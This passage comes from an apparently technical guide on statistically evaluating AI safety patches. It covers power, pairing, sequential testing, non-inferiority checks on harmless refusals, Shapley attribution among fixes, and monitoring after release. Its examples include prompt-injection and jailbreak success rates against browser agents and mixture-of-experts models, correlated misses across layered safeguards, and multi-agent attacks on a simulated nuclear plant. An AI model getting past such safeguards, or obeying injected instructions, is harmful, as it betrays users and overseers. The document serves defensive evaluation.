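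But the 123 cases come from 29 scenarios, about 4.2 per scenario, and cases in the same scenario probably resemble one another. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3.2 × 0.5, or 2.6. The interval then runs from about −3 to 28 points, which includes zero, meaning no improvement. The 0.5 is an assumption, since Anthropic did not publish results by scenario, but the interval would include zero at any correlation above about 0.23.

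Pairing could narrow the interval again. If Anthropic ran the same cases with and without the safeguards, and the safeguards blocked about 15 of 29 successful attacks without letting any new ones through, the interval would be about 6 to 18 points if the cases were independent. It would be about 3 to 22 points if the changes within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5. The published percentages aren't enough to determine the interval. They also don't match a single run of each of the 123 cases, since 13 successes would be 10.6% and 14 would be 11.4%, so Anthropic may have run some cases more than once.

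A statistically significant difference also would not mean the agent was safe enough to use. Willison accepted the published figures and still called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate".

### How many cases a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For separate samples with true failure rates p0 and p1, a test at the 5% level needs about

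n = 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)]/(p0 − p1)²

independent cases per version. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 sets the power.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Independent cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 8% | 5% | about 1,060 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 |

With 1,000 prompts per version, the test in the running example has 78% power, so it would miss a real drop in the failure rate from 8% to 5% more than a fifth of the time. A result that isn't significant is therefore weak evidence that a patch failed.

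The safer a system becomes, the more cases it takes to show a further improvement. Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeed against Opus 4.8 on an internal test, different from the one used in the pilot. Detecting a fall from 0.08% to 0.04% would take about 59,000 independent cases per version. At such rates, a developer may learn more from a harder test set or stronger attackers than from a larger sample.

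Pairing reduces the number of cases needed. If 7% of prompts change outcome, as in the split of 50 and 20, about 600 prompts run on both versions are enough to detect the 3-point fall. Clustering increases the number needed, from the 2,300 cases in the table to about 6,000 with the design effect of 2.6 assumed for the browser pilot.

### More prompts or more repeats

A developer who can afford 10,000 runs of each version could send 10,000 prompts once or 1,000 prompts ten times. The variance of the measured change is

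(variance between prompts + variance within prompts/K)/n,

where n is the number of prompts and K is the number of runs per prompt. The variance between prompts measures how much the patch's true effect differs from one prompt to another. The variance within prompts comes from random outputs. More repeats reduce only the second part, while more prompts reduce both.

The best choice depends on which part is larger. The table gives the margin of error at 95% confidence for two versions of the running example. In the first, 160 prompts each fail half the time and the patch lowers that rate to 31%. In the second, outputs never vary and the patch repairs 50 prompts and breaks 20.

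| Test | Random outputs | Outputs that never vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | ±1.7 points | ±1.6 points |
| 1,000 prompts, ten times each | ±0.7 points | ±1.6 points |
| 10,000 prompts, once each | ±0.6 points | ±0.5 points |

New prompts are always at least as good as repeats if they cost nothing extra and come from the same source. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different measurement. In practice somebody has to write and check each prompt. The best number of repeats is then the square root of

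(cost of a new prompt/cost of a repeat) × (variance within prompts/variance between prompts).

If adding a new prompt takes as much work as running ten repeats, the best number of repeats per prompt is about 13 for the random outputs in the table and one for the outputs that never vary.

Published advice on repeats seems contradictory, partly because researchers measure different things. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated single scores on MMLU. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget on new questions first. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that repeats helped a lot. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was about 11 points with separate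 samples, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many answers. Pairing had already removed most of the variation in difficulty, so random outputs caused most of the remaining noise. Before-and-after tests of a patch are more like Wang's comparisons.

Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and therefore the failure rate that the test estimates.

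Kübler and colleagues propose dropping questions whose results hardly ever change. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and removed those with the same result every time, which cut the test almost in half but kept 86% of the changes caused by compressing the model. This method makes sense for detecting small losses of accuracy, but it would be a mistake for a safety patch because it removes both the prompts that always fail, which the patch should repair, and the prompts that always pass, where a new failure would be most surprising.

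Sometimes money is better spent on more judges than on repeated runs. Messing had three judge models score 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. Repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%. Going from one judge and one wording of the judging instructions to three of each halved the standard error but cost nine times as much. The gain would probably be smaller in a before-and-after test, because a single judge's general strictness affects both scores and partly cancels out when they are compared.

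### Testing many patches

If 20 useless patches each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A developer runs the same kind of risk by testing one patch in 20 categories of harm, or with 20 versions of the failure rate, and reporting the one that improved.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 patches, a p-value has to be below 0.25%. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less sensitive. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. In the running example, the paired result (p = 0.0004) would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100 patches, while the result from separate samples would remain significant after a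 correction for at most seven patches.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) applies a related idea to choosing among many configurations of a system. The procedure assumes that each configuration exceeds the permitted failure rate until a test rejects that assumption. This suits safety decisions because a small or noisy test leaves a configuration unapproved.

These corrections limit false positives but do not remove the winner's curse, so the developer still needs fresh cases to measure how much the chosen patch helps.

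### Stopping when the result looks good

Developers often look at results as they come in and stop once the improvement is significant. Each look adds another chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced looks, each at the 5% level, a useless patch passes about 14% of the time, and with ten looks about 19%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) makes the general point that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when the data determine when to stop.

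One solution is to plan the looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. With five evenly spaced looks, a p-value threshold of about 1.6% at each look keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

Other tests let the developer check the results after every prompt. They work like a series of bets against the claim that the patch does nothing. The developer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each prompt whose result changes. A bet might multiply the money by 1.4 after a repair and by 0.6 after a new failure. If the claim is true, repairs and new failures are equally likely, so on average the money neither grows nor shrinks, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however long the betting continues. The developer can therefore stop and reject the claim as soon as the money reaches $20, with a false positive rate of at most 5%.

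For the 50 repairs and 20 new failures in the running example, the total is

1.4^50 × 0.6^20 ≈ $740.

If repairs and new failures arrived in a steady ratio of five to two, the total would pass $20 after about 32 changed prompts, before half of the 1,000 prompts had been run. This flexibility weakens the result for a developer who runs all the prompts anyway. A final total of $740 guarantees only a p-value below 1/740, about 0.0014, compared with 0.0004 from the exact test. The developer must also choose each bet before seeing the result, run the prompts in random order and avoid treating related prompts as independent.

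Statisticians call the running total an e-process. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses this betting approach to detect changes in a model's behaviour, and *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) provides similar tests for separate groups. According to *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026), sequential testing goes back to the US Navy's search for more efficient tests during the Second World War, and such tests typically need far fewer cases on average than tests of a fixed size. With the betting version, if the first test is inconclusive, a second team can also run more cases and multiply its total by the first team's.

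### Checking that harmless behaviour has not got worse

A patch also shouldn't make the model refuse more harmless requests, and the lack of a statistically significant increase is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Suppose the developer runs both versions on 1,000 harmless prompts. The old version refuses 20 and the patched version refuses 26, with 16 newly refused and 10 no longer refused. McNemar's test gives z = 1.2, which is not significant, but the 95% interval for the change in the refusal rate runs from a fall of 0.4 percentage points to a rise of 1.6. On a busy service, a rise of 1.6 points would mean many more harmless requests refused.

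A non-inferiority test deals with this by requiring evidence that any increase in refusals is acceptably small. The developer sets a margin, the largest acceptable increase, and approves the patch only if the whole interval lies below it. The patch passes with a margin of 2 points, but the result is inconclusive with a margin of 1 point. If the patch had no effect on refusals and 2.6% of results changed at random, the developer would need about 2,000 prompts for an 80% chance of passing with the 1-point margin. A margin of 0.1 points would require about 200,000.

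Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) provide a worked example from safety in *SafeStart*. Some models send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. Engineers can make these models faster by using fewer subnetworks per token, but the researchers found that this can weaken refusals. They sent nine models 472 harmful requests, both plainly and inside two jailbreaks. Their main analysis covered seven of the models and used exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction over 21 comparisons. With a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse, the faster setting significantly raised the attack success rate on three models, including Qwen1.5-MoE, where it rose from 46.6% to 65.0%.

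Their patch, SafeStart, uses all the usual subnetworks for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to the faster setting. Potraghloo and colleagues tested it on 889 held-out requests, with an analysis they had fixed before generating any responses. They asked whether the attack success rate was still within 3 points of the original model's:

| Model | Rise with the faster setting | Rise with SafeStart | Shown to be within 3 points |
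|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 points | 0.6 points | Yes |
| OLMoE | 10.3 points | 0.8 points | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 points | 2.6 points | No |

DeepSeek's rise of 2.6 points is below the 3-point margin, but the uncertainty around it extends past 3 points, so the patch did not pass. Someone who looked only at the average of the three rises might have concluded that the problem was solved.

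The 3-point margin is still open to criticism because it is as large as the entire improvement in the running example, and Potraghloo and colleagues acknowledge that they set it after running the first two models. But when they reran the unpatched models with the prompts in a different order, they saw net changes of up to 2.75 points, so a much smaller margin would have required more data. If a test is too small to show that harm is below a tolerable level, the developer needs to run a larger test rather than widen the margin.

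### A rule fixed in advance

The developer should write down the decision rule before testing. It needs the smallest reduction in failures that would justify the patch and the largest harm that the developer would tolerate. For the running example, using the single-attempt failure rate, it might read:

> The team runs both versions once on the same 1,000 harmful prompts and the same 1,000 harmless prompts, all sampled from recent traffic. It then calculates 97.5% confidence intervals for the changes in failure and refusal rates, allowing for related prompts. It ships the patch if three conditions hold: the failure rate fell by more than 1 percentage point across its whole interval, refusals of harmless prompts rose by less than 1 point across theirs, and no new failure that recurs on repeated runs could help someone cause deaths. It rejects the patch if there is such a failure, or if either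 interval lies entirely on the wrong side of its limit. Otherwise, it adds 9,000 new prompts to each inconclusive test and repeats the analysis once. If any condition is still unmet, it does not ship the patch.

The intervals are at 97.5% because the developer may look twice, and two 2.5% chances of error add up to at most 5%. Having several conditions requires no further correction because the patch must meet all of them. A correction would be needed if meeting any one were enough.

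If the prompts are independent, the interval for the drop in the failure rate is 1.1 to 4.9 points, so the patch meets the first condition. With separate samples, the interval would have started at 0.5 points, and the patch would have failed the condition. Even with pairing, a patch that truly lowers the rate by 3 points has only about a 57% chance of meeting this condition at the first look. About 1,640 prompts would raise that chance to 80%.

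Suppose none of the 20 new failures is dangerous. The interval for the change in refusals of harmless prompts runs from −0.5 to 1.7 points, which is inconclusive, so the developer runs 9,000 more harmless prompts. If the results change at the same rates as before, the new interval is 0.2 to 0.96 points. It is now clear that the patch makes the model refuse more harmless requests, but the increase is below the limit, so the developer ships it. Without a limit set beforehand, a team eager to release could have stopped at the first result and reported no significant increase in refusals, while a team that disliked the patch could have rejected it because the second result showed a significant increase.

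## Dividing the credit among several fixes

Suppose the patch in the running example consists of a retrained model and a new filter. The fall from 80 failures to 50 is their combined effect. More tests of the old and new releases would measure that total more precisely but could not show how much each fix contributed. To find that out, the developer has to test versions that contain only one of the fixes.

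### Testing every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of fixes. Two fixes make four versions, and running each on the 1,000 prompts might give these invented failure counts:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 55 |
| Retrained model | 60 | 50 |

Retraining prevents 20 failures without the filter but only 5 with it, an average of 12.5. The filter prevents 25 failures without retraining and 10 with it, an average of 17.5. The two averages add up to 30, the number of failures the fixes prevent together.

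Statisticians say two fixes interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Here the fixes prevent 20 and 25 failures separately but only 30 together, so their effects overlap by 15 failures.

The individual prompts may show where the overlap comes from. Suppose neither fix causes new failures, and the 30 repaired prompts consist of 5 that only retraining repairs, 10 that only the filter repairs and 15 that either one repairs. For those 15, there is no fact about which fix deserves the credit, because each would have been enough. The averages split them equally, giving retraining 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 and the filter 10 + 7.5 = 17.5. An average contribution therefore describes a fix's effect across the whole test and does not assign credit for any single repair. As with the potential outcomes earlier, other patterns of individual results could produce the same four totals.

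A factorial design uses data efficiently because every run helps estimate the effect of every fix. With 4,000 runs, the developer can compare 2,000 with retraining against 2,000 without it, then regroup the same runs to assess the filter. The interaction between the two fixes is harder to measure because its standard error is twice that of an average effect, so measuring it equally precisely takes about four times as many prompts.

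### Adding or removing one fix at a time

A method that takes less work is to add each fix to the old version by itself. In the invented example, the two effects add up to 45, more than the 30 failures that the whole patch prevented. Another is to remove each fix from the finished system, which researchers call an ablation. Removing retraining adds 5 failures and removing the filter adds 10, a total of only 15. When fixes overlap, the first method double-counts the failures that either fix can prevent alone, and the second omits them.

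Ablation can make a useful defence look worthless. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against attacks that try to make a model leak information. An output filter stopped every attack, whether used alone or with all the other defences, so removing the others made no difference. But when the researchers removed the filter and kept the rest, only 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, and the worst of these scored 0.1 for severity. The other defences would matter a great deal if an attacker found a way round the filter.

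Ablation is still the right test for a developer who wants to know whether to drop a particular fix. But testing two fixes one at a time does not show that they can both be dropped. If two filters catch the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, while removing both lets all those attacks through.

How much credit each fix gets also depends on what the developer measures. In *AgentVisor* (2026), which presents a layered defence for AI agents, removing one check raised the success rate of direct injections to 38.95%, and removing another raised the rate for indirect injections to 13.33%. A third component strips out the injected instruction and lets the agent carry on with the user's task. Replacing it with simple blocking cut the share of tasks completed under direct attack from 85.56% to zero. A developer who counted only successful attacks could easily have judged that component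 unnecessary.

### When there are too many combinations

Each extra fix doubles the number of combinations, so ten fixes make 1,024. A fractional factorial design tests only a chosen subset of these combinations, but it can't separate some effects from one another.

Suppose the developer adds a third fix to the invented patch, a new system prompt that in fact does nothing. Instead of all eight combinations, the developer tests each fix alone and then all three together:

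| Version | Failures |
|---|---|
| System prompt only | 80 |
| Retraining only | 60 |
| Filter only | 55 |
| All three | 50 |

The two versions with the new system prompt average 65 failures and the two without it average 57.5, so the useless prompt seems to add 7.5 failures. That figure is half of the overlap between retraining and the filter, which this design cannot separate from the effect of the system prompt. Testing the other four combinations would give an error of the same size in the opposite direction, and the two errors would cancel.

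Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations reduces this problem. For ten fixes, a standard design with 32 combinations separates the fixes' average effects from interactions between pairs, and one with 128 can also measure every pairwise interaction. Both designs assume that interactions among three or more fixes are negligible.

### Anthropic's browser agent

In November 2025, Anthropic published a set of results from which outsiders can work out this kind of division. It tested four models in its browser agent with an automated attacker that combined known prompt-injection techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The rates are shares of the attacks that the model encountered:

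| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

When a user moves from Sonnet 4.5 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the improved ones, the attack success rate falls from 10.8% to 1.4%, or 9.4 points. If we count the change of model first, we credit it with 3.2 points (10.8% to 7.6%) and the safeguards with 6.2. If we count the safeguards first, we credit them with 8.9 points (10.8% to 1.9%) and the change of model with only 0.5.

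Banks have the same difficulty when they explain why a forecast changed after several inputs were updated. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that the effects of the changes add up to the total in any order, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one order. In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed sharing a group's winnings by averaging each member's contribution over all possible orders in which members could join. Here the model gets (3.2 + 0.5)/2, or 1.85 points, and the safeguards get (6.2 + 8.9)/2, or 7.55.

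For k fixes, let v(S) be the fall in the failure rate when only the fixes in the set S are installed. The Shapley value of fix i is

sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)!/k!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of fixes in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the fixes in S come before i. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) lists the properties that make this division attractive. The shares add up to the total, a fix that never changes anything gets zero, and two fixes with identical effects get equal shares. Contributions to separate outcomes, such as two kinds of failure, can also be added together. With two fixes, Shapley values equal the factorial averages. With three or more, the two can differ, and the factorial averages may not add up to the total. An exact calculation generally needs all the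 combinations, and *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) notes that the work can double with each added factor.

### What the average means

Changing models lowers the attack success rate by 3.2 points with the old safeguards and by 0.5 points with the improved ones. The model's Shapley value, 1.85 points, is the average of these, so no user would see a fall of that size. For a developer who already has the improved safeguards and is deciding whether to pay for Opus 4.5, the relevant figure is 0.5. The Shapley value is more useful for summarising what each change contributed to a finished release, when there is no reason to favour one order of the changes over the other. Crediting the safeguards with 80% of the reduction also doesn't mean that they stopped 80% of the attacks that no longer succeed, since many of those might have failed against either change alone.

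Much of the overlap in this example arises because the improved safeguards cut the success rate by 82% on both models, leaving fewer attacks for a better model to resist. The change of model cut the rate by 30% with the old safeguards and 26% with the improved ones. The two changes overlap by 2.7 percentage points, but they hardly interact when measured as percentage reductions. A report that mentions an interaction should therefore state whether it is measured in percentage points or percentage reductions.

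Chance also affects these results, since each figure comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. With 2,500 independent attempts, the 0.5 points would have a margin of error of about 0.7, so the model may have added nothing once the improved safeguards were in place. The two Shapley values would each have a margin of about 0.9 points. The true margins are probably wider, because attempts in the same environment may not be independent, and at 100 attempts per environment these results may come from only two or three dozen environments.

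Each of the two changes has more than one part. Anthropic improved both the classifiers that detect injections and the way the system guides the model after a detection, and the figures don't show how much each contributed to the 7.55 points. Opus 4.5 also differs from Sonnet 4.5 in many ways besides its training against prompt injection.

### Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), a document describing the company's tests of the model, contains a similar comparison on a harder browser test. It used 129 environments with ten attempts in each. With extended reasoning on, the results included:

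| Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Attempts, safeguards | Environments broken, no safeguards | Environments broken, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% | 14.0% | 6.2% |

Attempts succeeded about five times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos Preview without safeguards, but about a fifth as often with them. A developer who had measured the safeguards only on Mythos Preview would have credited them with lowering the success rate by 3.5 points, though they lowered it by 31 points on Opus 4.8. The reversal may be luck, because the percentages of environments broken correspond to five for Opus 4.8 and eight for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview clearly lost the large lead it had without safeguards.

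The success rate fell by 39.5 points from Opus 4.7 without safeguards to Opus 4.8 with them. The Shapley values attribute 6.1 of those points to the new model and 33.4 to the safeguards. The new model lowered the success rate by 8.5 points (21%) without the safeguards and by 3.7 points (88%) with them. The same results can therefore be used to claim that the two changes overlap, if the effect is measured in points, or that they reinforce each other, if it is measured as a percentage reduction.

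This division is uncertain for two reasons. Professional red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the other models, which probably makes Opus 4.8 look more robust than it is. The safeguards also include probes, which are detectors trained on a model's internal representations, so the safeguards may differ between the two models. If they do, some of the improvement credited to the new model came from better probes.

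### Layers that miss the same attacks

Developers sometimes estimate the strength of several defences by multiplying their miss rates. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, this predicts that 1% will get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers with miss rates p1 and p2 on the same inputs:

share missed by both = p1 × p2 + ρ√[p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2)].

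Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. Multiplying the miss rates assumes that ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.5, then 5.5% of attacks get past both filters, and if ρ is 1, the second filter catches nothing that the first one misses.

Two filters' misses can be correlated even if the filters work in different ways, because some attacks are harder for both to catch. Suppose each filter misses 82% of attacks in a rare language, which make up a tenth of the total, and 2% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 6.8% of attacks get past both, nearly seven times the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks.

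Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, using 100 harmful requests and an attacker that adapted to each defence. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. The other six together cut it to 57%. Multiplying the success rates measured with each of those six alone gives 14%, which is too low partly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. A more careful estimate, which counted only requests that succeeded against each of the six alone, gave 47%, still too low. None of the four pairs of safeguards they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

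The combined safeguards also refused more harmless prompts than the separate tests suggested. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone, but the full stack refused 83. The developer therefore needs to run harmless prompts through the combinations as well.

Logs of what each layer blocked can't replace these tests. On Llama-2, one detector blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed how many attacks succeeded, because almost everything it blocked would have failed anyway. The credit each layer deserves also depends on the attacker. A second attacker, which rewrote its own prompts and had a thirtieth of the first attacker's search budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the best safeguard, compared with 3% for the first.

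According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), probes inspect the content its browser agent receives, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions. The card states that these two layers fail independently because they act at different points. With both on, one attempt across the 129 environments succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none succeeded against Opus 5. This is strong evidence that the combination works on those attacks, but it doesn't show that the layers fail independently. An injection that looks like ordinary text might also try to trigger an ordinary-looking action, and so get past both layers. To test independence, Anthropic would have to publish results for each layer alone, including which attacks each one missed.

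### Fixes that change each other's effects

Fixes can also reinforce or undermine each other. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, simulated the control room of a nuclear power plant run by five AI agents, all using the same model. Attackers sent the agents messages over several turns, and an attack succeeded if the plant lost a critical safety function. The researchers tested every combination of two defences, an agent acting as safety adviser and a block of ten guardrail rules, with 72 attack sessions for each. When the plant started in a steady state, the success rates were:

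| Defences | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Adviser only | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Guardrails only | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Both | 1.4% | 43.1% |

With GPT-5.4-mini, the defences lowered the rate by 8.3 and 5.6 points separately, but by 25 points together. With Claude Haiku 4.5, each lowered it by 4.9 points alone, but together they raised it by 4.9. The Shapley values for Haiku would attribute an increase of about 2.5 points to each defence, although each seemed to help when used alone. The results may have differed between models because of the adviser, which ran on the same model as the other agents. In the logs, the Haiku adviser approved many requests from impostors that the GPT adviser rejected.

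These interactions are less certain than they look. With 72 sessions per combination, the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by only about 1.3 standard errors for either model. Lee and colleagues urge caution about the 1.4% and 43.1% figures, which come from a single configuration and random seed. When the plant started with an accident instead, adding the adviser alone to GPT-5.4-mini raised the rate from 23.6% to 40.3%. Averaged over both starting conditions, with and without guardrails, the adviser lowered that model's rate by 2.8 percentage points, but its effect in each case ranged from a 19.4-point fall to a 16.7-point rise.

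One fix can break another. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defences against attackers who plant false information in an agent's memory. When the researchers stacked all four, one could no longer reach the memory store and failed on every question. They noticed because the program crashed, and they warn that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result. Before comparing combinations of fixes, a developer should check that every fix in each combination is running.

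A safeguard can also lose value when the underlying model improves. When a classifier flags certain requests to Opus 5, Anthropic passes them to the older Opus 4.8. This made the system score slightly worse on some measures of alignment, because Opus 5 behaved better than Opus 4.8. Anthropic still considers the arrangement safer overall, since Opus 4.8 is less capable.

### When old versions can no longer be run

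Developers withdraw old models, and outsiders can rarely combine a company's old model with its new filter. If results exist only for the old and new releases, they don't show how much each change contributed. If Anthropic had published only the 10.8% and 1.4% figures, the 9.4-point fall could have been due entirely to the model, entirely to the safeguards, or to any mixture of the two. One change might even have made things worse while the other more than made up for it.

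One intermediate result narrows the range. If Anthropic had also published the 7.6% rate for Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards, we would know that the model change gets 3.2 points of credit when counted first. Its credit when counted last would still depend on the missing rate for Sonnet 4.5 with the improved safeguards. If neither change ever makes the system easier to attack, that rate lies between 1.4% and 10.8%, so the model's Shapley value is between 1.6 and 6.3 points and the safeguards' is between 3.1 and 7.8.

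We can get a single estimate by making the stronger assumption that the safeguards cut the success rate by the same percentage on both models. The missing rate would then be 10.8 × 1.4/7.6, or 2.0%, very close to the 1.9% that Anthropic measured. But the same method would have been far off for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, predicting 3.3% from the other three rates when the measured rate was 0.5%.

*Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* proposes methods for dividing credit when some combinations of fixes are missing. A developer can also treat changes that cannot be separated as one fix and give them joint credit. Keeping old models, filters and system prompts runnable, and giving each fix its own switch, avoids much of the problem.

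## Watching for failures after release and estimating those not yet seen

All the tests described so far use requests that a developer or a red team chose. After release, users and attackers choose the requests, including ones nobody thought to test. The developer sees only the failures that someone reports or a monitoring program detects, and the number of these depends on much more than the patch.

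### Why recorded failures can fall

Suppose a service records 80 failures in the week before a patch and 50 in a week after it. The number to expect is

requests × share of requests that are attacks × failure rate per attack × share of failures detected.

If any one of these drops by 37.5%, recorded failures drop from 80 to 50:

| | Requests | Attacks | Failure rate | Detected | Failures recorded |
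|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 1,000,000 | 0.20% | 8% | 50% | 80 |
| People use the service less | 625,000 | 0.20% | 8% | 50% | 50 |
| Attackers go elsewhere | 1,000,000 | 0.125% | 8% | 50% | 50 |
| The patch works | 1,000,000 | 0.20% | 5% | 50% | 50 |
| The monitor misses more | 1,000,000 | 0.20% | 8% | 31% | 50 |

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that organisations rarely record exposure, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, so nobody can turn their failure counts into rates. For self-driving cars, the paper adjusts for miles driven. It calls for public registries that include similar figures for AI, such as hours of work or numbers of tool calls.

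Attacks are hard to count, unlike requests, because a failed attack often looks like an ordinary request. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often jailbreaks would succeed across a whole population of users. It treats the share of attackers as an adjustable number and scales its estimate in proportion, so if the real share is twice the assumed one, the real rate is twice the estimate. Attackers may also leave because the patch frustrates them, which helps the company but does little for the public if they succeed with a competitor's model.

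A patch can change which failures are detected. A retrained model might word its harmful answers in ways the monitor misses, or a new filter might expose failures that previously went unnoticed, so that the count rises while the true number falls. Users also stop reporting a problem once everyone knows about it. The blind labelling described earlier can check for these changes in detection. In the table, though, only 160 of a million requests really fail before the patch, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain one or two failures. The developer therefore has to sample suspicious conversations more heavily and reweight the results.

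### Releasing the patch to some users first

A developer can avoid most of these problems by giving the patch to a randomly chosen half of the accounts. The same holidays, news stories and newly published jailbreaks then affect both halves. If the monitor works equally well on both versions, a difference larger than chance would produce is due to the patch.

This comparison also assumes that one group's treatment does not affect the other group, and attackers can easily break that assumption. Suppose each group would receive 1,000 attacks, of which 80 succeed on the old version and 50 on the patched one. Some attackers who meet refusals on the patched version then move 200 attacks to second accounts that still have the old one. The patched group has 40 failures and the unpatched group has 96, so the patch seems to have cut failures by 58% instead of 37.5%.

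Early results mostly reflect attacks written for the old version, since attackers have little reason to adapt while half of all accounts remain easy to attack. Keeping a small group unpatched for several months would show whether the benefit lasts, but leaving those users with a known weakness is hard to justify if the harm could be severe. The developer could instead run the old version on copies of live requests and hide its answers. This protects users but properly tests only single messages, because attackers cannot respond to the old version's refusals if they never see them.

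A single attacker can cause dozens of failures, so the analysis should treat accounts, not requests, as the independent units. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends wider margins of error when counts vary more than they would if events were independent. For example, the difference between 80 failures in one group and 50 in another of equal size would be 2.6 times its standard error if failures were independent, but only 1.3 times if bursts of failures made the variance four times as large.

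Companies often release a patch to one country or product first, without choosing at random. The remaining users can still serve as a comparison if failure rates in both groups would have changed by the same proportion without the patch. Suppose failures per million requests fall from 80 to 50 in the patched product and from 100 to 75 in the unpatched one. Without the patch, we would have expected the patched product's rate to fall by a quarter too, from 80 to 60, so the patch's estimated effect is only the drop from 60 to 50, or 17%. This estimate is too high if the company chose the first product because its failures had just spiked.

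### When everyone gets the patch at once

If no unpatched group exists, the developer can compare failures after the patch with the earlier trend, a method called interrupted time series. It assumes that the trend would have continued without the patch and that nothing else changed when the patch arrived. Suppose the service had 98, 92, 86 and 80 failures in the four weeks before the patch and 50 in the fifth week after it. The count was already falling by six a week, so it would have reached 50 without the patch if the trend had continued, and there is no sign that the patch did anything. A developer needs many weeks of data from before and after the patch to distinguish its effect from the trend. Reuters tested Grok only twice, in the middle and near the end of January, which is too few times to do this.

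A sudden drop in failures is more persuasive than a gradual one, but it can also happen for unknown reasons. *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, by Littlewood and Sofer, analyses failure records that John Musa of Bell Labs published from several software projects. In one record, called System 40, failures became significantly rarer overall but not within either half, which suggests an abrupt improvement about halfway through. Musa could recall nothing about the testing that would explain it. A team that had installed a patch at that moment would probably have credited the patch.

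A developer can get stronger evidence by switching the patch off again and checking whether failures return. If the patch is a filter, the developer could switch it off at randomly chosen hours, although attackers might notice and wait for those hours.

### What a test with no failures proves

A patch may work so well that tests find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time, we solve

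(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

With 95% confidence, 3,000 clean trials put the failure rate below 0.1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that such a statement means a system with a worse failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%. At that rate, a service that faces a million attacks could still have up to 1,000 failures.

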